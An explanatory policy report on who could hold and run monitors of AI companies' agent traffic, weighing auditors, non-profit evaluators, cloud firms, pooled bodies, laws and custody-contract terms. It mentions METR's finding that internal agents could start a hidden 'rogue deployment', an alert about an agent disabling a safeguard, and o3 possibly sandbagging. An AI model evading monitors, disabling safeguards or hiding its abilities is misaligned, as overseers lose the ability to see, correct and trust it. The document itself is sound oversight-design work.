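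On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter about embedded evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wanted evaluators to meet at least three conditions: frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, they have no other significant business with those companies, and they accept no payment that depends on their findings.

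Accenture's other work conflicts with the letter. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to promote Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic said it would involve about 30,000 Accenture staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that the companies didn't address this possible conflict in their press releases about the evaluation work. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, Anthropic could decline to renew it.

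An evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude would know that thousands of colleagues were trying to sell it, and could feel pressure to write a favourable report even if nobody at Anthropic asked for one. Accountants had a similar problem in 2000, when Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit, and a custody contract could include the same rule.

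A large firm has practical advantages as a custodian. It can employ analysts around the clock, it already handles many clients' confidential records, and it has enough money to compensate an operator for a leak. But its powers would come only from the contract, and it would have to obey court orders to hand over the data.

### A non-profit evaluator

METR probably has the most relevant experience. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of how such models are monitored. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

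Foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute fund METR, which refuses money from AI companies and donations from their frontier AI staff but accepts large amounts of free model use. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It has also disclosed that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

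Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it would be less useful for a stream of alerts that the public never sees.

Money would be a bigger problem than friendships. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Reading all the traffic in the running example would cost about $36 million a year, so that sum would cover one developer's traffic for just under two years, with nothing left for staff. Reading a 5% sample would cost about $1.8 million a year, which a non-profit could afford without relying on free access to the operator's models.

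Evaluators also have little bargaining power. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four, though the voluntary standard it follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A custodian in the same position might have to accept whatever part of the traffic the operator offered.

METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a custodian's archive would be a bigger target.

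### The cloud company that already hosts the model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' AI models, so they already handle traffic that the models' developers may never see. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, its prompt goes to a copy of the model in an account that Amazon controls. According to Amazon's documentation, developers can't enter these accounts and don't receive customers' prompts or the models' answers. Amazon traditionally didn't keep the text unless the customer turned on logging, but under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, the cloud company keeps the record.

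Microsoft's arrangement for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud is closer to third-party custody. Under its standard terms, Microsoft has been able to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, search them automatically for abuse and have its own staff read some of the flagged ones. Approved customers can opt out of the storage and human review. According to Microsoft's documentation, OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts or answers. Microsoft therefore hosts the monitor, holds the record and receives the alerts for models that another company developed.

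The developer presumably still receives usage totals, since it needs them to calculate its share of the revenue. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it also receives alerts without the conversations that triggered them.

These services show that a developer can let another company run its model and hold the traffic. But they monitor customers for misuse, and the developer's own agents don't pass through a reseller. The cloud company isn't neutral either. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and all three develop competing models. An alert that led a developer to pause its agents might reduce the cloud company's income from renting out chips.

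A cloud company could help the custodian monitor internal agents without reading any transcripts. If the developer in the running example rents its machines, the cloud company knows how many chips the developer uses and how much data enters and leaves. The custodian could compare those figures with the mirrored traffic, as described earlier, instead of relying on the developer's own count. This wouldn't work for data centres the developer owns, and if the developer rents from several companies, the custodian would need reports from all of them.

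Cloud companies have large security teams, though a single break-in could expose both the original traffic and the copy. They also receive many government demands for data. In June 2025, a legal director at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval.

### A body that AI companies fund together

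Anthropic wants funding for evaluators to come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum persuade its founding members to provide the first money. If five companies paid equal shares, a company that disliked an alert could withdraw only 20% of the budget.

Pooling helps less when all the companies want the same thing, such as a higher threshold that produces fewer alerts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members a lot of discretion. A joint custodian that took this approach might let each company choose which agents to include.

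Joint funding has worked in the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. It keeps its reports confidential but shows chief executives how their plants compare with others, and its ratings affect insurance costs. It is backed by a government regulator that can shut down a plant. An AI body would have much less influence without similar backing.

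Government could also make payment compulsory, as it does for many American banks, whose fees fund the Comptroller's office. But companies shouldn't be able to choose which body receives the money. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its corporate structure and moved from the Comptroller's office to the Office of Thrift Supervision. The thrift office, which Congress later abolished, also depended on fees and had a reputation for lighter supervision.

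| Candidate | Skill | Security | Main conflict of interest | Legal powers | Government demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Uneven, but it can hire experts | Uneven | Political pressure, and staff who later join the industry | Can compel access and impose fines | Already part of the government |
| Commercial auditor | Can recruit quickly | Usually strong | Fees and other sales to the operator | Only its contract | Must obey valid orders and can afford lawyers |
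| Non-profit evaluator | High, but with few people | Limited by its budget | Free model access and personal ties | Only its contract | Must obey valid orders, with less money to contest them |
| Cloud company | High | Strong, but one break-in could expose both copies | Stakes in developers and competing models | Can suspend service under its contract | Frequent, sometimes from several countries |
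| Joint industry body | Depends on members' money and staff | Unproven | Members may all prefer fewer alerts | Whatever its members sign | One order could reach several developers' data |

No candidate does well on every criterion, so it may be better to divide the work. For internal agents, a specialist non-profit or auditor could run the monitor, funded by a compulsory fee, while cloud companies supplied the chip counts. A regulator could receive only the serious alerts, so it wouldn't need to store the transcripts.

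### What the highest assurance levels require

Choosing a good custodian doesn't settle how much the public can conclude from its reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system.
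- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also examine risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to take still less for granted. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

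Auditors need more access to provide a higher level of assurance. This access can include a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read it on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing things, such as safety culture, periodically and review major events as they happened. Automated monitoring would continuously check fast-changing things, such as software settings. For example, if an audit of Anthropic had assumed that its classifiers covered every platform, findings based on that assumption could have expired as soon as an automated check detected that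 a flag had switched the classifiers off for contractors.

A custodian with mirrored traffic could provide part of this continuous checking. Reaching AAL-4 would also require independent checks that the mirror was complete, such as the chip counts and network taps described earlier, and auditors would need enough access to find out what any unexplained computing was for. An AAL-2 audit wouldn't require an outside copy of the traffic.

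### Does any law require outside custody?

No law or proposal discussed here appears to require an AI company to place its monitor or live traffic with an outsider, though several would give outsiders a right to examine the company.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. They also leave the logs with the operator, and probably wouldn't cover internal coding agents, which aren't normally high-risk under the Act.

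For general-purpose models, the Commission has a stronger power under Article 92. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough to establish it. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

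In its comments on the Commission's access powers, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed the inclusion of every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. It argued that some risks don't show up when evaluators can only send requests to a model. As an example, it cited METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR considered "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately performed badly to hide its abilities.

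These powers could support a thorough inspection, but they are designed for particular evaluations. Under Article 78, the Commission must protect trade secrets, request only the data it strictly needs and delete the data when it no longer needs them. A permanent copy of all traffic would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also has developers keep records for the AI Office, but these are documentation about the model, held for ten years and provided on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

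#### The United States

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have a defence against some lawsuits. Each body would propose its own way of checking developers, so a body could perhaps require a live feed for certification, though the bill doesn't. AB 1405, from the same year, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help an operator or regulator check a custodian's record, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to hire a custodian.

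NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required outside evaluation of AI models. Illinois's SB 315 appears to be an exception, since it requires independent audits of large developers. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan without holding the company's traffic, so these audits are not a form of outside custody.

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary and doesn't specify what access the evaluator would have. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the Accord, although the assessors had limited access.

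The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have experts outside the AI companies judge whether the companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), this would create a market for independent verification and move expertise out of the companies. That could produce more organisations able to act as custodians, but judging a safety plan is a different task from monitoring live traffic.

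An operator and a custodian can therefore agree on outside custody if they respect the limits on users' data and other companies' secrets. But the law provides no standard terms, so they have to write their own.

### What a custody contract would need

#### Who can dismiss the custodian

If the operator could end the contract at any time, it could do so just after an embarrassing alert. The contract could instead run for three years, and the operator could dismiss the custodian early only if an independent arbitrator confirmed a serious breach. The operator could pay each year's fee in advance into an account that it couldn't withdraw from. If the custodian had to leave, it would keep receiving traffic until its replacement was ready.

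The contract should also require that, if an operator or one of its rivals buys the custodian, the archive and the monitor pass to a new custodian before the sale takes effect. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire turned it down.

An operator's control over individual staff can have much the same effect as dismissal. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of its assessors' research teams. An operator has good reason to reject someone who is about to join a rival, but it should have to explain any rejection, and the custodian should choose the replacement.

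#### Who receives the alerts

The contract should name who receives alerts at each level of severity and set deadlines. A minor alert could go only to the operator's security team. For a serious alert, such as one about an agent disabling a safeguard, the custodian could notify the safety lead and a board committee within 30 minutes, then inform a regulator if nobody has contained the problem within a day. No alert should go to anyone it implicates.

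A critical alert might need to reach the regulator immediately, as a short description chosen from a list the two sides had agreed on in advance.

#### Who pays for a leak or a missed warning

If a custodian leaked eight months of research secrets, the loss could reach $1 billion on the earlier estimate. A non-profit with $71 million couldn't pay that, and unlimited liability might leave only the largest commercial firms willing to take the job. The custodian could instead be liable only up to the limit of its insurance, with the operator bearing the rest unless the custodian had been reckless. But insurance may be hard to get, because insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to resolve those requests.

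A different rule should apply when the monitor misses an attack. If the custodian had to pay for every missed attack, it would lower the alert threshold until the monitor flagged almost everything. It would be fairer to judge the custodian on whether it kept the monitor running, read the agreed share of the traffic and passed on alerts in time. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. The operator should stay responsible for what its agents do. Otherwise, it could use the lack of an alert from the custodian as an excuse.

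#### Who audits the custodian

The custodian needs an inspector that neither it nor the operator chooses. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. The new body could withdraw a custodian's accreditation, and government would approve the body's standards.

The inspector could test the monitor by adding synthetic attacks to the mirrored traffic. Suppose the custodian promises to catch 80% of a certain kind of attack, and the inspector inserts 50 examples and requires the monitor to catch at least 35. A monitor that really catches 80% would fail only about 3% of the time, while one that catches 60% would still pass about 10% of the time. Requiring the monitor to pass a second test with 50 new examples would reduce that 10% to about 1%.

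The custodian must not know which transcripts are tests. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used stolen information about which audits the oversight board planned to inspect and altered their records of past work. A custodian with similar advance knowledge could pass every test with a monitor that missed most real attacks. The inspector should therefore choose the test transcripts itself and keep them secret, though the operator's engineers may have to help make them look like ordinary traffic.
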